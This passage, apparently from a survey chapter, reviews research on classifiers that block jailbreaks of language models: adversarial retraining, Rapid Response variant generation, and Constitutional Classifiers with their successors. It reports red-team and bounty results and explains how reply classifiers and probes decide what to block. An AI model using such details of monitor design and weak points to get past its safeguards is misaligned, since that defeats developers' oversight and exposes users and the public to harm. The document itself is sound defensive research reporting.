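Retraining doubled the effort an attack required, but at 26 minutes per failure, one contractor could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day. Most passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions, so retraining had removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

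The remaining failures seemed milder. One researcher rated ten failures from each version of the classifier without knowing which version they came from, and found that those from later versions tended to imply an injury rather than describe it. But when members of the research team used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently. The contractors' times are therefore weak evidence of how long a more skilled attacker would need.

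Retraining did not harm performance on ordinary passages. In a test set of about 100,000 passages, every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious continuations, which was too few for the test to show an improvement.

This low miss rate depended on a very strict threshold. The classifier blocked any continuation to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious, and so rejected a quarter of harmless ones. The story generator could write a replacement, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A spam filter cannot replace a legitimate message that it blocks. Ziegler and colleagues called their work exploratory and concluded that adversarial training had made the classifier more robust to attacks like those in training but had not eliminated failures. They called for stronger attacks and better ways to measure very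 low failure rates.

### One observed attack, a thousand copies

Paraphrasing found examples reduces the work of labelling as well as searching. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) use this idea to defend language models. They accept that new jailbreaks will work at first, and try to shorten the time before they are blocked. Once a developer finds one example of a jailbreak, a language model writes up to 1,000 variants in the same style that ask for other harmful things. The developer then retrains a classifier on the variants and harmless requests, and sets its threshold so that it refuses no more than before.

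Peng and colleagues tested retraining on variants of observed attacks, using six published attack strategies and three language models. After one example of each strategy, retraining cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified forms absent from training by a factor of more than 15. Averaged over familiar and modified attacks, the success rate was 12% when the classifier trained only on repetitions of the observed example and about 1.3% when it trained on the full number of variants.

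In a simpler defence, a language model wrote text patterns to block the observed attacks. On familiar attacks this did nearly as well as retraining, but it lost much more of its advantage on modified ones. Retraining also raised refusals of harmless requests only slightly, though this may be partly due to training on requests from the same collection as the test requests.

The modified attacks came from fixed test sets, so they show how far the retrained classifier generalises, but not how long it would resist someone who studies it and adapts. Peng and colleagues note that attackers who know the method might design attacks around it. Peng and colleagues also assume that a slower check can identify harmful replies after the user has received them. The approach suits misuse that takes many exchanges with a model, because the developer has time to respond, but retraining comes too late if a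 single answer can do great harm.

### Training data written from rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start before any attack has occurred. In their early experiments at Anthropic, they had trained a language model itself to resist attacks that testers had found, but the resistance did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. They turned to separate classifiers and produced the training data as follows:

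1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In chemistry, explaining the properties of household products is permitted and helping someone obtain restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without training to refuse harmful requests writes requests of every kind on the list, and replies to them.
3. Programs translate, paraphrase and reformat these examples without changing their meaning.
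4. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones, which supply further examples.
5. The developers add a large pool of harmless material and train one classifier for requests and another for replies.

Step 4 replaces an attack oracle but isn't guaranteed to find the strongest attack. The labels come from the rules, so nobody has to label each example. When the developers notice a weakness, they can change the rules or the rewriting programs, generate new data and retrain. More training data and more kinds of rewriting generally made the classifiers more robust.

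The classifier for replies runs while the model is still writing. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Because a single estimate that is too high can cut off a harmless reply, towards the end of training the developers score the classifier on its highest estimate so far, which penalises even one such error.

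Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a first version, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all ten test questions even half as fully as an unprotected model would. But this version was unusable because it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

For a second version, the developers greatly extended the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. Automatically generated attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. Refusals on live traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human attacks had tested the earlier version, which refused 44% of conversations, too many for practical use, so they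 don't show how well people would have done against the second version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that participants in a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak for the first generation of classifiers.

### What the next generation changed

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested that generation further, found weaknesses and compared three successors. The table counts serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew out answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as complete as an unprotected model's answer.

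| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

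Cunningham and colleagues first extended the classifier's input from the request alone to both the request and the reply. This change required no new kind of training. As with spam in images, the defender gained by using information that the old classifier did not have.

The last system begins with a probe, a simple linear classifier that uses the numbers the language model already computes while it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final decision combined both scores. Since a false alarm by the probe only triggers a second check, its threshold can be strict without annoying users.

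Anthropic reports that the final refusal rate, 0.05%, is 87% lower than the 0.38% from the year before. It is about a third lower than the 0.073% refusal rate of the older design as rebuilt for the new tests.

The evidence on robustness is weaker than the table suggests. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but would have produced one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the rewards and test questions changed partway through the series.

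Nobody found a universal jailbreak during an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system. Bounty participants also found none for the preceding two-stage system, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that automated attacks and training data closer to live traffic could improve the classifiers further. Live data would bring back some of the risk that Nelson and colleagues demonstrated. Sharma and colleagues had built their pool of harmless examples from outside contractors' material instead of users' conversations, so an attacker could not add to it simply by using the service.
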